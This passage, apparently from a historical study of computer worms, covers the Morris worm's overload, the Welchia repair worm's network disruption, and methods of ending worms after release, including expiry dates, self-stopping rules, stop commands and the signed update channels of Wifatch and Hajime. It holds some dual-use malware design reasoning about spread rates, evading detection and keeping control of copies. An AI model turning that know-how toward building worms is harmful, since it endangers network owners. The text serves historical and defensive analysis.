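A colleague of Seeley's then killed the copies, but 21 minutes later new ones had pushed the load to 27. He shut the computer down. Later that night the load reached 37 even though he was killing copies continuously. Spafford reports that the load on Princeton's main machine reached 68 before the machine crashed.

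Morris had expected restarts to limit the number of copies, since a copy stopped running when its computer shut down, typically every week or two. That might have worked if 70 copies had taken a week to arrive. At Utah, they arrived so fast that clearing the machine helped its users for only a few minutes.

### The figure of 6,000

Most accounts say that the worm infected about 6,000 computers. According to Eichin and Rochlis, who were at MIT at the time, the number came from reporters. On the evening after the release, two MIT officials told a television crew that the Internet had 60,000 computers and that perhaps 10% of the 2,000 at MIT were infected. The 10% was "a pure guess", but reporters applied it to the whole Internet and got 6,000. Some explained how they had arrived at the figure, while others wrote only that the worm had infected at least that many computers.

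*Computer Security*, a 1989 report to Congress by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), says that the worm had "reportedly" infected up to 6,000 computers. The GAO's web summary of the report leaves out "reportedly".

There is no good count to replace it. Spafford writes that the worm affected less than 5% of the machines, which would be under 3,000, but he does not show how he got this. In a message that Eichin and Rochlis quote, someone at Stanford wrote on the Friday that the worm had reached most of the roughly 2,500 Unix machines on that campus. If that was right, Stanford would account for a large part of Spafford's maximum. It seems safe to say that the worm reached thousands of machines.

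The costs are also uncertain. The Second Circuit gives estimates ranging from $200 to more than $53,000 for each site that dealt with the worm. According to the GAO, the main losses were computer time and staff time, and there was apparently no permanent damage. People whose computers never ran a copy lost service too. The US military closed the mail links between its network and the ARPANET for almost a day, and many sites disconnected from the Internet.

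### The warning that arrived two days late

When Morris realized how fast the worm was spreading, he telephoned Andy Sudduth, a friend at Harvard. At 3:34 on Thursday morning, Eastern time, about nine and a half hours after the release, Sudduth posted an anonymous warning to a mailing list for network specialists. He wrote that there might be a virus loose on the Internet and gave three steps for keeping it out. According to Seeley, Sudduth also passed on the gist of a message from the worm's author, "I'm sorry".

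The advice was good and covered the flaw in finger, which nobody fighting the worm had yet understood. A programmer at Berkeley worked out the flaw about four and a half hours later, but his colleagues did not read his email until that evening. Berkeley published a fix only at 10:18 that night, almost 19 hours after Sudduth's message.

But hardly anyone saw the message in time. At 3:47 a.m. it reached a computer that forwarded mail between networks, and it got stuck there. Seeley says the operators had shut that computer down to fight the worm, while the Second Circuit says the route was clogged. Eichin and Rochlis say the message was delayed there for 20 hours, but the mail headers they print show nearly 47. It reached MIT on Saturday morning, more than two days after Sudduth had sent it. By then programmers at MIT and Berkeley had finished analyzing the worm's code.

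Even an earlier message would not have stopped the running copies. The worm had no mechanism to stop it spreading, so Morris could only use the network it had disrupted to tell other people how to remove it.

### Would a better number have prevented the harm?

Even if Morris had chosen a lower rate, such as one in 700, the worm might still have done harm, because the copies that skipped the check may not have been the main cause of the overload. Spafford thinks they probably were. Seeley treats them as one cause among several, alongside the slow exit of the losing copies and the missing records, and Eichin and Rochlis put more weight on the timing errors. Nobody seems to have measured how much each contributed.

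A smaller fraction would have slowed the growth. In the rough calculation above, the fraction that keeps the number of copies steady is one in seven for a group of eight computers, about one in 700 for a group of about 700, and about one in 2,500 for a group of 2,500, as at Stanford. The right fraction therefore depends on how many computers can reach one another, which varied from site to site.

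Before the release, Morris could have used his legitimate access to computers at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley to count how many other machines each one was set up to trust. He could also have started ten copies together on one busy computer. That test would have shown that far more than one in seven copies could escape the check, and it would have shown how long a copy kept working after it had lost.

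Testing the worm on an isolated network was feasible. The MIT team connected two workstations to traffic-monitoring equipment, separated them from the rest of the network, and had a captured copy running there less than three hours later. Seeley suggested a computer simulation of the limits, but as a way to understand the worm afterwards.

Most of the evidence of Morris's testing concerns breaking into machines. Mail logs at Cornell show trials of the attack on the mail program from 19 October, two weeks before the release. Federal officials told Spafford they also had records of early versions running on campus machines, but he does not say what those trials covered. From the code, he thought the worm's author had done little testing or had released it too early, though he concedes that testing more than the separate parts would not have been simple.

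Morris could not have measured the number of arrivals on the real Internet through a private test, only by releasing the worm. The number depended on how many of the 60,000 computers had the flaws, which of them trusted which, and what hundreds of administrators would do once they noticed the worm. It also depended on the fraction itself, because more persisting copies meant more arrivals. Morris could have estimated the number, and the Second Circuit says he underestimated it.

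With a fixed limit, Morris would not have needed to estimate how often copies would reach a machine. PERVADE allowed one copy per directory, however often people played the game. Letting a fraction of the worm's copies ignore the check meant that the number running could rise with the number of arrivals. Morris could have made every new copy obey the check and quit immediately if it lost. With the timing errors fixed, that would probably have prevented most of the overload. But any administrator could then have kept the worm out by faking a reply that a copy was already running, and he had decided not to allow that. A smaller fraction would still have let some copies ignore a fake reply, but it would only have delayed the overload.

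Even if the worm had kept to one copy per computer, administrators would still have had to work out what it did. An administrator who finds an unknown program cannot tell from the low load that it is harmless. Spafford writes that people commonly feared the worm was secretly altering files while they looked for a cure. To find out, teams at Berkeley and MIT worked through the night to reconstruct its code, and the Berkeley version came to more than 3,200 lines.

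## How Welchia repaired computers and overloaded networks

Much of the Morris worm's harm came from copies piling up on the same computer. Welchia, a repair worm that appeared in August 2003, ran only one copy per computer, but the short messages each copy sent while looking for more computers brought some networks close to a standstill.

### Blaster and Welchia

On 16 July 2003, Microsoft announced a vulnerability in the part of Windows that lets programs on one computer call programs on another, and released a patch. Many owners did not install it, and on 11 August a worm called Blaster began to spread through the vulnerability. At first the number of infected computers doubled about every nine minutes, and within a week there were more than 100,000. Blaster could make Windows restart unexpectedly, and on certain dates its copies tried to overload windowsupdate.com, a Microsoft address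 for downloading patches.

Welchia, which some antivirus companies called Nachi, appeared on 18 August. Three analysts at the security company Symantec (Ferrie, Perriot and Ször) took its code apart for the October 2003 issue of Virus Bulletin, a specialist magazine. Griffith (2004), in *Nachi to the Rescue?*, studied the worm on test computers, though the company outbreak he describes is fictitious. According to these two accounts, Welchia worked roughly like this:

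1. A running copy breaks into another computer through the hole that Blaster used, or through a second one in Microsoft's web server, known since March 2003.
2. It looks for its own file on the new computer and stops if the file is there. Otherwise it makes the computer download the worm. When the new copy starts, it checks for a marker that any running copy sets, and quits if it finds one.
3. The new copy installs itself so that it will start whenever Windows does.
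4. It ends any running program called "msblast" and deletes Blaster's file.
5. It checks the date on the computer's clock. If the year is 2004, it removes itself.
6. If Microsoft's patch for Blaster's hole is missing, it tries to download the patch from Microsoft and install it.
7. It restarts the computer so that the patch takes effect.
8. It pings other addresses and tries to break into any computer that replies.

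The accounts differ on details. Griffith puts the date check before the download in his summary but after it in his longer description. He also writes that Welchia attacked both Windows 2000 and Windows XP through the hole Blaster used, but Virus Bulletin and the antivirus company F-Secure say this attack worked only on Windows XP.

The check in step 2 worked where Morris's had failed, because every new copy followed it. But nothing limited how many computers ran a copy, or how fast each copy scanned for more computers to infect. Computers kept scanning after Welchia repaired them, so each repair added to the traffic.

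Welchia was less disruptive than Blaster to the computers it entered. Blaster's attack crashed the Windows service it exploited, which caused the unexpected restarts, while Welchia's left the service running. Welchia also attacked the web server, but according to Virus Bulletin, this attack could succeed only on certain systems set up for East Asian scripts. On a typical English-language Windows 2000 computer, it stopped the web server without installing either the worm or the repair.

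### Where the pings went, and how fast

Before each stage of its scan, a copy looked up the address of microsoft.com to find out whether it had an internet connection. If the lookup failed, it waited ten minutes and tried again. Virus Bulletin gives four stages:

| Stage | Addresses pinged | Hole tried on computers that replied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the host's own block of 65,536, in order | Blaster's |
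| 2 | three nearby blocks, 196,608 addresses | Blaster's |
| 3 | one block of 65,536, chosen from a built-in list of 76 | web server |
| 4 | 65,536 random addresses within certain ranges | either |

That comes to 393,216 addresses. The copy then checked for Blaster again and started over. A quirk in the attack code made it skip any address containing the number 197, which excluded less than 1% of a typical block.

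Pinging first makes sense for a worm because most address blocks have many unused addresses, and a ping is an easy way to check whether a computer is there. Blaster did not ping first. It tried to connect to 20 addresses at a time and scanned slowly.

The best clue to Welchia's speed is a rule that administrators could load into their network monitors. It raised an alarm when one computer sent at least 1,000 of the worm's pings in a minute, and the rule's author expected an infected computer to trigger it every minute. The true rate must have varied with the computer and its connection, but 1,000 pings a minute is a reasonable figure for calculations, though it may be low.

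Each ping was 92 bytes long, with 28 bytes of addressing and control information and 64 bytes of filler. At 1,000 pings a minute, the traffic works out as follows:

| | One host | 1,000 hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Pings to cover one block | 65,536 | 65.5 million |
| Data for one block | 6 megabytes | 6 gigabytes |
| Data for all four stages | 36 megabytes | 36 gigabytes |
| Pings per second | 17 | 16,700 |
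| Data per second | 0.012 megabits | 12 megabits |

One host would cover its own block in about 66 minutes and all four stages in about six and a half hours.

A single infected host on an ordinary connection would have added little noticeable traffic. The load came from many hosts repeating the same search. The copies did not share their results, so if 1,000 infected hosts were in the same address block, each one pinged the whole block. One sweep of 6 megabytes would have located nearly every computer that was switched on and would answer a ping. The 1,000 hosts used 6 gigabytes to do this, and later did it again. The segments of the PARC worms had exchanged status reports to keep track of one another. Welchia sent no such reports, but its duplicate searches produced far more traffic than the reports would have.

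### Why small messages overloaded large machines

In 2003, twelve megabits a second was more than many companies' internet connections could carry. Fast internal networks could easily carry that much traffic, but Welchia still disrupted them because their routers, the machines that pass messages between networks, had trouble handling so many different addresses.

*Nachi Worm Mitigation Recommendations* (2003), a notice from the router maker Cisco, explains part of this. On some routers, the main processor had to work out where to send the first message to each new address. The router stored the answer so that later messages to that address could take a faster path. This works well when people keep contacting the same few servers, but nearly all of Welchia's pings went to addresses the router had not handled recently, so they took the slow path. Storing all the answers could also use up the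 router's memory. Cisco recommended a different forwarding method that avoided the problem, but many of its customers had evidently not switched it on.

Pings to unused addresses caused extra work. The router had to broadcast a request to every computer on the local network to find which one had the address, and none replied. It might also send back a message that the address was unreachable. Suppose the block in the calculation holds 5,000 computers, 1,000 of them infected. About 92% of its addresses are then unused, and while all the infected computers are in stage 1, they send those addresses about 15,400 pings a second, each of which can trigger an unanswered request.

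Reports from the time fit this explanation. Within hours of the outbreak, SANS Internet Storm Center's *Increase in ICMP scans* recorded a "remarkable increase" in pings, all carrying the same filler. Pearson ran a center at Indiana University that shared security information among American universities. In *Urgent* (2003), a warning to a mailing list for university security staff, he passed on reports of serious slowdowns at several universities. On 27 August he wrote that pings and related messages were peaking at about 450,000 a second on Abilene, a fast network connecting those universities. He added that local routers were sending many queries about unused addresses, and that this had made some of the routers unstable.

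If all 450,000 messages were Welchia's pings, they would amount to about 330 megabits a second. About 27,000 hosts, each sending 1,000 pings a minute and all of them across Abilene, would be needed to produce that many. Some of the messages must have had other causes. A week earlier, Pearson had warned that he had no direct evidence linking the increase to Welchia, though he thought the worm accounted for some of it.

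The clearest evidence comes from one router at Williams College in Massachusetts, where Charbonneau helped run the network. In *ICMP on Abilene*, his reply to Pearson's message, Charbonneau (2003) reported that the router's processor had been running at 100%. The load fell to about 45% when he set the router to discard 92-byte pings.

Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* instead attributes the overload to too many computers on the same network downloading the patch at once. Downloads may have added to the trouble in the first hours at large companies. The files that the patch replaced on Windows 2000 come to about 1.6 megabytes, and 1,000 downloads of that size would fill a 10-megabit connection for more than 20 minutes. But a computer needs the patch only once, and the overload went on for weeks. Discarding pings also would not have helped Charbonneau much if downloads had been the problem,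 so the pings seem to have caused most of the overload.

### The Navy, Air Canada and the cash machines

The best-documented case is the Navy Marine Corps Intranet, a network that the contractor EDS ran for the US Navy's offices. According to Route Fifty's *Navy fences in Welchia worm*, the worm struck at 3:05 p.m., apparently on Monday 18 August, the day antivirus companies first identified it. It affected only the unclassified part of the network.

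Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* reports that Welchia infected thousands of systems and brought web services on 50,000 PCs nearly to a standstill. The Navy's network had 96,815 users at the time, so about half of them lost most of their web service, and most of those affected probably did not have Welchia on their own computers. The worm also affected email and shared files. The Navy had contained it by Wednesday morning, and the network never shut down.

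Blaster had never got into this network, because the Navy's antivirus software already recognized it. Welchia therefore had no infection to remove there and could only install Microsoft's patch, which the Navy already had. The Navy had been testing the patch because earlier ones had caused problems, and was about to install it that week. Captain Chris Christopher, a deputy director of the program, said, "We were erring on the side of caution." He wished the Navy had sent the patch out two days earlier.

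This is a fair argument for patching faster, and the Navy took it that way. It is a poor argument for Welchia, which would have installed on working computers a patch that their owner had not finished testing. (Whether a repair without the owner's consent can be justified at all is a separate matter.)

Much less is on record about Air Canada. OODA Loop, a site that summarizes security news, lists the airline among the organizations whose networks Welchia "infiltrated". Its summary does not give the number of computers affected or mention flights or passengers. It says that Welchia brought down some networks, but not whether Air Canada's was one of them.

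Welchia also reached cash machines. Poulsen (2003), in *Nachi worm infected Diebold ATMs*, reports that the manufacturer Diebold confirmed infections at two financial institutions in August. He calls this the first confirmed case of malicious code getting into cash machines. The machines ran a version of Windows XP, and Diebold had not installed the patch, although it had been available for more than a month. A Diebold director said the company tested every patch and many machines needed a visit from a technician.

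Once infected, the cash machines began scanning. The banks' security systems detected the unusual traffic and automatically cut the machines off from the network. Technicians cleaned many of them the same day. Diebold did not name the institutions or say how many machines were involved. Poulsen's article also mentions 13,000 Bank of America cash machines, which a different worm, Slammer, had stopped in January 2003 by flooding the network they used.

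### Harm from the defenses

The banks' own defenses took the cash machines out of service by disconnecting them. This was a sensible response to the worm, which caused the outage only indirectly. The distinction between the worm's direct effects and the effects of the response to it matters more for the US State Department, where Welchia turned up on Tuesday 23 September 2003.

The department checked every visa applicant against the Consular Lookout and Support System (CLASS), a database of suspected terrorists and criminals. CLASS was unavailable for several hours that Tuesday, and the department could not issue visas. CBS News' *Virus Shuts Down U.S. Visa System* quotes an internal message to embassies saying CLASS was down "due to a virus found in the system". A separate message said staff had detected Welchia at one facility.

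The next day, the department gave a different account. In IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus*, spokeswoman Mary Swann said that the worm had infected Windows computers on the unclassified network in Washington, and that the department had quarantined the network that CLASS used. She denied that the worm had infected CLASS itself and said that security precautions were the only cause of the interruption, which lasted from noon until 9 p.m. Email, however, slowed as a direct result of the worm.

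The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. The first message went out while staff were still dealing with the problem, and its writer could easily have described a worm on the department's network as "in the system". The department had a reason to play down an infection of its terrorist database, and Swann could not say how many computers were infected or how the worm had got in. But her account is more specific and came later, so it is probably more accurate. If so, the nine hours without visa checks resulted from a precaution against the worm.

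Defensive measures caused smaller problems in many other places. Some universities blocked all pings, and Pearson passed on reports that this interfered with a Microsoft directory service. He recommended blocking only 92-byte pings, which stopped the worm too, because a copy attacked only computers that had replied to its ping. But Windows' own tool for tracing the route to another computer also used 92-byte pings. Geo. (2003) complained in *Worm side effects*, a post to a security mailing list, that the filters had broken this tool. He added that providers used them because the worm's scanning was crashing the equipment that many of them relied on for dial-up customers.

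Cisco warned that cruder filters could stop some routers and internet telephones from starting up, because these devices fetched their software the same way Welchia copied itself. In *92 Byte ICMP Blocking Problem*, Sears writes that after his company started blocking 92-byte pings, customers complained that they could not reach their mail servers. His only evidence of a link was the timing, and he was asking other operators whether they had seen the same problem.

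Some of these filters stayed in place for years. In May 2009, schilling (2009) asked in *Is Nachi Worm Mitigation Measure Still Necessary in Campus?* whether it was safe to remove a network filter that was still discarding the pings, breaking the Windows tool and giving the processors extra work.

The cleanup also disrupted people's work. The Navy's help desk told users that an automatic update would restart their PCs and that they might lose unsaved work. Many administrators were still busy with Blaster, and Naraine (2003), in *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc*, calls the new worm "a nightmare" for them.

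### What the repairs were worth

Welchia did the most good on home computers that ran English-language Windows XP, connected directly to the internet and had owners who never installed patches. It could remove Blaster, end the unexpected restarts and close the security hole Blaster used. That mattered because other programs were using the same hole, including one that let an outsider control the computer remotely.

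Welchia could complete the repair only under certain conditions. It recognized only the original Blaster, and Griffith notes that two Blaster variants were already spreading when Welchia appeared. It carried eight addresses for the patch, covering Windows 2000 and XP in English, Korean and two forms of Chinese. Virus Bulletin lists Japan among the places where Welchia tried to install the patch, but none of the addresses was for the Japanese version.

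Some organizations let their computers reach the web only through a proxy, an intermediate server that handles all requests. Griffith found that Welchia ignored the proxy settings. On such a network, the download would fail but the copy would still scan neighboring computers, adding traffic without making any repairs.

Even when Welchia downloaded the patch, the worm may not have installed it correctly. Microsoft's *Virus alert about the Nachi worm* says that the worm "improperly installs" the patch, and that this may leave the computer vulnerable and cause problems for anyone who later installs the patch correctly. F-Secure writes that the patching was "not always successful" and advises owners to check it.

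It is hard to judge how serious this was, because Microsoft says only that the hole "may" have stayed open and not how often it did. Microsoft does say that the patch did not appear in the Windows list of installed programs, even after a correct installation. An administrator who relied on that list would think the computer still needed the patch.

Welchia also never patched the web server hole that it exploited. By October 2003, Microsoft had replaced the patch for the hole Blaster used with one that fixed further flaws, so even a perfect repair would have been out of date within weeks.

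There is no good count of the computers that Welchia patched, or even of those it infected. CBS News gives "hundreds of thousands" for Welchia and Blaster together.

It is just as hard to know what Blaster would have done without Welchia. The number of computers spreading Blaster began to fall within eight hours of the outbreak, and for about four days it halved roughly every 12 hours. This steep fall was over by the time Welchia appeared, a week after Blaster, so Welchia didn't cause it. Welchia didn't eliminate Blaster either. A year later, Blaster was still scanning from more than 200,000 addresses over two months, though some computers change address and are counted more than once. That number might have been higher without Welchia, but these measurements can't show whether it would have been, though simulations of competing worms can explore the question.

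Welchia probably helped some computer owners, but its overall benefit was probably small. It disrupted the Navy's work and gave the Navy almost no benefit.

### The open port

The argument about Welchia's purpose is partly about port 707, which was usually open on an infected computer. A port is a numbered channel on which a program can accept connections from other computers. A page on Cisco's community site says that the worm used port 707 "to perform malicious jobs", which makes it sound like a backdoor, a hidden way for an outsider to control the computer later. CUHK's *MSBLAST.D (W32/Nachi) Worm*, which describes an infection of a decoy computer at a Hong Kong university, says that the worm created a remote command line on that port.

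According to Virus Bulletin, when a copy of Welchia breaks into a new computer, that computer connects back to the attacking host and receives commands to download the worm. The port for this connection was supposed to be a random one between 666 and 765, but a programming error made it 707 on most systems. Cisco's notice also describes port 707 as the channel for the download commands.

The accounts are easy to reconcile. A command line runs briefly on the victim, as CUHK says, but the open port is on the attacker. Each infected computer then becomes an attacker and opens the port itself, which is why Griffith found it open on his infected test computer. Somebody who examined only that computer could easily mistake the port for a backdoor. The analysis of the code is better evidence, and it shows that the port is part of how the worm spreads.

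The arrangement was still unsafe. The worm also started a small file server to distribute copies of itself, using a file transfer method that requires no password. Griffith counts these as two new holes on every infected computer.

### What the author may have wanted

Nobody knows who wrote Welchia. The closest thing to a statement from its creator is a line of text in the code, which F-Secure reproduces. It includes "I love my wife & baby", "Welcome Chian", "Notice: 2004 will remove myself" and "sorry zhongli", with smiling faces in between. "Chian" may be a misspelling of "China". It is unclear who or what "zhongli" was.

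The text is friendly in tone, and its notice about 2004 was true, but the worm never displayed it. Only people who took the code apart would find it, so owners of infected computers could not learn from it what had happened or when the infection would end.

The rest of Welchia's code is better evidence of good intentions than the smiling faces. The worm removed Blaster, downloaded a patch from Microsoft, ran only one copy per computer, had an expiry date, and stopped if a user told Windows to stop it. An author who only wanted to cause damage would not have needed most of these features.

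Other features fit less well with a public service. Welchia installed itself under names that sounded like parts of Windows and copied the descriptions of genuine Windows services. Most of the 76 blocks on its built-in list belonged to Chinese organizations, and according to Virus Bulletin, somebody had probably scanned them in advance for vulnerable computers. The web server attack was unrelated to Blaster and let Welchia infect computers that Blaster could not reach.

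A selfish intruder would also remove a rival and block others from getting in. Griffith points out that most attackers patch the hole they came in through, to keep other attackers out. For this reason the Symantec analysts preferred to call Welchia a "jealous worm". The expiry date counts against this reading, though, because an intruder who wanted to keep the computers would be unlikely to plan to give them all up within five months.

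Geo. guesses that Welchia's author made the pings 92 bytes because the Windows tracing tool used the same size, and assumed that nobody would break Windows to stop a worm the author thought was harmless. If the guess is right, the author meant well but also wanted to make the worm hard to block, much as Morris had wanted to prevent administrators from keeping his worm out.

A mistaken author seems likelier than a malicious one, but the code cannot settle it.

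A later variant, Welchia.B, does not settle the question either. Virus Bulletin's *More core wars* (2004) reports that it appeared on 12 February 2004. It removed a different worm, Mydoom.A, and downloaded Microsoft patches. Mydoom.A was programmed to stop spreading that same day, so Welchia.B arrived when its target was about to become much less of a problem. The same person may have written both versions of Welchia, or somebody else may have adapted the first.

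### January 2004

Welchia was programmed to remove itself in 2004, but it checked the date only when it started. Virus Bulletin had pointed out in October that a computer that nobody restarted would carry on scanning on New Year's Day. F-Secure told owners who did not want to wait that they could set the clock to 2004 and restart the computer, and the worm would remove itself.

In *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath*, a message to a mailing list for network operators on 20 January, Van Dussen (2004) wrote that traffic had "finally returned to normal". He had been tracking the worm since August. He estimated that people had cleaned only about 20 to 30 percent of the infected hosts before the new year. Welchia had apparently deleted itself from the rest when they restarted after that.

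He does not explain how he made the estimate, and he was unsure whether thousands or millions of hosts remained. But the fall in traffic after 1 January is hard to explain otherwise. If his percentages are roughly right, the expiry date removed Welchia from two to four times as many computers as administrators and owners had cleaned in four and a half months.

According to Griffith, the date check looked only for the year 2004, not later years. An infected computer that stayed switched off for all of 2004 would therefore have started scanning again in 2005.

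## Stopping or changing copies after release

Welchia's expiry date removed more copies than administrators and owners did together, but the author had to choose it before release. When the worm started overloading networks in August 2003, the author apparently had no way to make it expire sooner.

An author can prepare for the end of a worm in four ways:

- an expiry date, on which each copy removes itself
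- a rule by which each copy stops itself when it detects some condition
- a stop command that the author sends later
- an authenticated update channel, through which the author sends new instructions or a new version of the program, and each copy checks that they are genuine.

Expiry dates and stopping rules work even if the author has lost contact with the copies. Stop commands and updates need that contact, but they let the author respond to events nobody foresaw.

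### Expiry dates

The author has to know roughly how long the job will take to choose an expiry date. The worm disappears before it has finished if the date is too early, and a fault can do damage for months if it is too late. Even a short-lived worm can spread widely. At Blaster's early pace, there is time for 160 doublings in a day, so a worm like that would reach nearly every vulnerable computer long before an expiry date set for the next morning.

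The date also has to be the same for every copy. If each copy instead removed itself a week after it arrived, it could make another copy on its sixth day, and that one would run for a week of its own. The worm could continue this way indefinitely, even though no copy runs for more than seven days.

An expiry date can fail if the computer's clock is wrong. This matters most on household devices such as routers and cameras, which often have no battery to keep the clock running when the power is off. A copy can get the date from a time server on the internet, but then it depends on the network again. A computer that is switched off on the expiry date will keep its copy until somebody switches it on, and a damaged copy may never run the instruction to remove itself.

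When an expiry date works, it removes only the worm. It doesn't restore files the worm deleted or repair patches it installed badly.

### Copies that stop themselves

A worm that scans at random can estimate how far it has spread by counting how many of the vulnerable computers it finds are already infected. Almost none are at first, but the share grows as the worm spreads. If 19 of the last 20 vulnerable computers that a copy found were already infected, then probably about 95% of all vulnerable computers are. The copy doesn't need the total number of vulnerable computers or any contact with the author to make this estimate.

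*Self-Stopping Worms* (Ma, Voelker and Savage, 2005) studied worms programmed to stop spreading on their own. In simulations, such worms could reach nearly all the vulnerable computers and then stop scanning, without sending extra messages to coordinate. The paper treated them as a threat because security staff often find infected computers by their scanning. A worm that had stopped scanning would be harder to find, and its copies could lie dormant until they received commands.

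The same rule could serve a well-meaning author, since much of Welchia's harm came from repaired computers that went on scanning for weeks. But copies that stop too soon leave computers unrepaired. One simple rule shows the trade-off. Each time a copy finds a computer that already has the worm, it stops spreading with probability 1/*k*. In a large network where every copy can reach every computer, and where stopped copies still show that they are present, the fraction *s* of vulnerable computers that the worm never reaches satisfies

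*s* = e^(−(*k* + 1)(1 − *s*)).

| *k* | Average number of infected computers found before stopping | Share of vulnerable computers missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 2 | 6% |
| 3 | 3 | 2% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.7% |

Having copies scan a little longer before they stop therefore helps a lot, at least when the assumptions hold, but the worm's author has to know in advance that they will. If copies mostly scan nearby addresses, each one samples only its own neighborhood and may stop while other networks are untouched. If a repair worm patches a computer and then deletes itself, later copies will find neither a vulnerable computer nor another copy there, so they will have no sign that the job is done unless the worm leaves a mark.

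Anyone can also fake the mark. An administrator could make copies stop early by setting up thousands of addresses that answer as if they were infected. Morris had worried about this kind of fake reply. Here it would give network owners a little control over the worm, though it could also leave other people's computers unrepaired.

The rule is slow when vulnerable computers are rare. If there are 100,000 of them among the internet's 4.3 billion addresses, a copy that tries 1,000 random addresses a minute finds one about every 43 minutes and needs more than 14 hours to find 20. Copies get the signal to stop only when most vulnerable computers already have a copy, so the rule can make the traffic end sooner but hardly limits its peak. It also doesn't remove the copies from their hosts.

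### Stop commands and the copies they miss

Before releasing a worm, its author must build a way to send a stop command to the copies, but does not need to predict what will go wrong. At PARC, one packet could reach every running segment because they were all on the same local network. No single packet can reach every computer on the internet, so an internet worm's author needs a list of hosts, a server that every copy contacts, or a peer-to-peer network in which the copies pass messages to one another.

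A stop command will miss computers that are switched off, cut off by a firewall or stuck behind congestion the worm has caused. Damaged copies may not respond to it. If the copies accept commands from anyone who sends the right message, an outsider can also forge one. A forged stop command might do little harm, but if the same channel accepts other commands, anyone who learns the format can take over the worm.

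Missing a few copies matters a great deal if they can still spread. Suppose a stop command works on 99% of 10,000 copies, leaving 100 whose number doubles every hour. After *t* hours there are 100 × 2^*t* copies, so the total returns to 10,000 in about 6.6 hours. If the command stops 99.9% of the copies, this takes about 10 hours, and if it stops all but one, 13.3 hours. Each tenfold reduction in the number of copies left running adds only about 3.3 hours.

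This assumes that the worm can reinfect computers where its copies have stopped. If stopping a copy also closes the security hole it used, the surviving copies have fewer computers to infect. Otherwise the author has to repeat the command, and it has to reach the surviving copies before they multiply.

Something like this seems to have happened to Mozi, a criminal worm that appeared in 2019 and spread to routers, cameras and video recorders. Mozi was not well-intentioned, but its shutdown is a large, well-measured test of a stop command. *Who killed Mozi*, published on the security company ESET's site WeLiveSecurity, reports that Mozi's activity fell suddenly in India on 8 August 2023 and in China on 16 August. ESET later found that somebody had sent the copies an order, eight times, to download an update that stopped the original program, replaced it and blocked several ways into the device.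 The replacement also set itself up to survive a restart.

Mozi kept spreading after this, although many people thought it had ended. *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, found an average of 12,501 infected hosts a day in 2025, still scanning and spreading the worm. Earlier studies it cites found about 17,000 in 2022 and between 10,000 and 20,000 in 2019. No new version or command appeared during the study, so probably nobody was controlling Mozi.

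It is not certain where these copies came from, but most likely the update missed some and they spread again. Mohammed and colleagues found that half of the copies lasted less than about ten and a half hours, which suggests that devices often lost the worm, perhaps by restarting, and caught it again. A device that was clean when the update went out would not have received it and could have been infected afterwards. New hosts also kept appearing. At one internet provider in Pakistan, the number of infected addresses rose from 4 to 1,014 around September 2025, although Mozi was using only old vulnerabilities. Mohammed and colleagues suspect that old devices had been added to the network.

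### Signed updates

An author can use an update channel to correct a worm as well as stop it. This makes the channel the most useful of the four methods, but also the most dangerous if someone else takes control of it.

The usual protection is a digital signature. The author keeps a private key secret and puts the matching public key in every copy. Only the private key can produce a valid signature, which each copy checks with the public key. A copy can therefore receive messages from any host, even an untrustworthy one, and reject those without a valid signature. Software companies protect updates from their central servers in much the same way.

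The author has to get the code that checks updates right before release, because a faulty check may not protect the update meant to fix it. The author also has to keep the private key safe for as long as any copy is running. Even then, an update reaches only connected copies and cannot undo what the earlier version did.

Two worms that spread to household devices in the 2010s used this method. They are the best evidence that an author can keep control of a program after it starts copying itself.

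### Linux.Wifatch

SecurityWeek (2015) reports that an independent researcher noticed unfamiliar programs running on his home router in November 2014. They belonged to a worm that the security company Symantec named Linux.Wifatch. It got into devices mostly through Telnet, an old remote-control service, by trying weak or default passwords.

Symantec (2015) monitored the Wifatch worm for months and estimated that it was on tens of thousands of devices. Wifatch joined a peer-to-peer network that distributed updates. It shut down Telnet to keep others out and left a message in its place telling owners to change their passwords and update the device's built-in software. It also tried to remove other malicious programs. It could set one make of security video recorder to restart every week. Symantec guessed that Wifatch could not defend these recorders properly and that a restart would at least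 clear out whatever was running.

Wifatch also had back doors through which its author could run almost anything on a host. Each command needed a valid signature, which Symantec thought reduced the risk of someone else taking over the network. Symantec found no code for attacks and observed no malicious use. The author had not disguised the code and had left in messages that made it easier to study.

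In October 2015 Wifatch's author replied to Symantec in the form of questions and answers. The author's stated reasons for writing Wifatch were, in order, learning, understanding, fun and "your (and our) security". The author called it an altruistic project and admitted feeling bad about using other people's resources, but argued that removing malicious programs saved more bandwidth and energy than Wifatch used. No measurements support this, though it is plausible for a device that had been attacking others around the clock.

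Asked whether owners could trust them not to do evil things, the author said yes, "but that is of no help", because somebody could steal the key no matter how well it was protected. The author thought a bug that let anybody in was even more likely. Asked whether owners should trust them, the author said, "Of course not, you should secure your device."

### Hajime

Hajime appeared in the autumn of 2016, at about the same time as Mirai, a worm that used household devices to flood websites with traffic. In *Hajime*, Edwards and Profetis (2016) describe setting up decoy devices to catch Mirai and catching the more sophisticated Hajime instead. Like Mirai, Hajime got in by trying default Telnet passwords.

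Hajime's copies updated themselves through BitTorrent, a public file-sharing system, without a central server. Each copy combined the current date with the name of its configuration file to make a search term, then looked this up in BitTorrent's shared directory to get the addresses of other hosts that had the file. The file listed the latest versions of Hajime's programs, and the copy downloaded any that were newer than its own.

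The search term changed every day, so a copy with the wrong date would look for the wrong file. Hajime therefore queried a time server when it started and used the device's own clock only if that failed. Some copies still had the wrong time in 2018.

The first version had a more serious weakness. Each file included 128 bytes that might have been a signature, but the program did not check them. Other copies could also send a message that opened a command line on the host, and because of a programming mistake, every copy encrypted its messages with the same key. An outsider who had worked out the format could probably have sent the worm commands.

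Hajime's author evidently read the report. According to Symantec's *Hajime worm battles Mirai for control of the Internet of Things* (2017), every bug that Edwards and Profetis had noted was gone by April 2017, and Hajime accepted only messages signed with the author's key. One such message began "Just a white hat, securing some systems" (a white hat is a hacker with good intentions) and ended with the name "Hajime Author", even though the researchers had invented the name Hajime. The author had therefore corrected a serious fault on a large number of devices after releasing the worm, which neither Morris nor, as far as anyone knows, Welchia's author could have done.

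On the devices it infected, Hajime blocked four ports that other worms were known to use. Symantec accepted that this made the devices safer, but only temporarily. The changes were held in memory, so a restart removed them and left the device with its old password, open to infection by any worm that found it.

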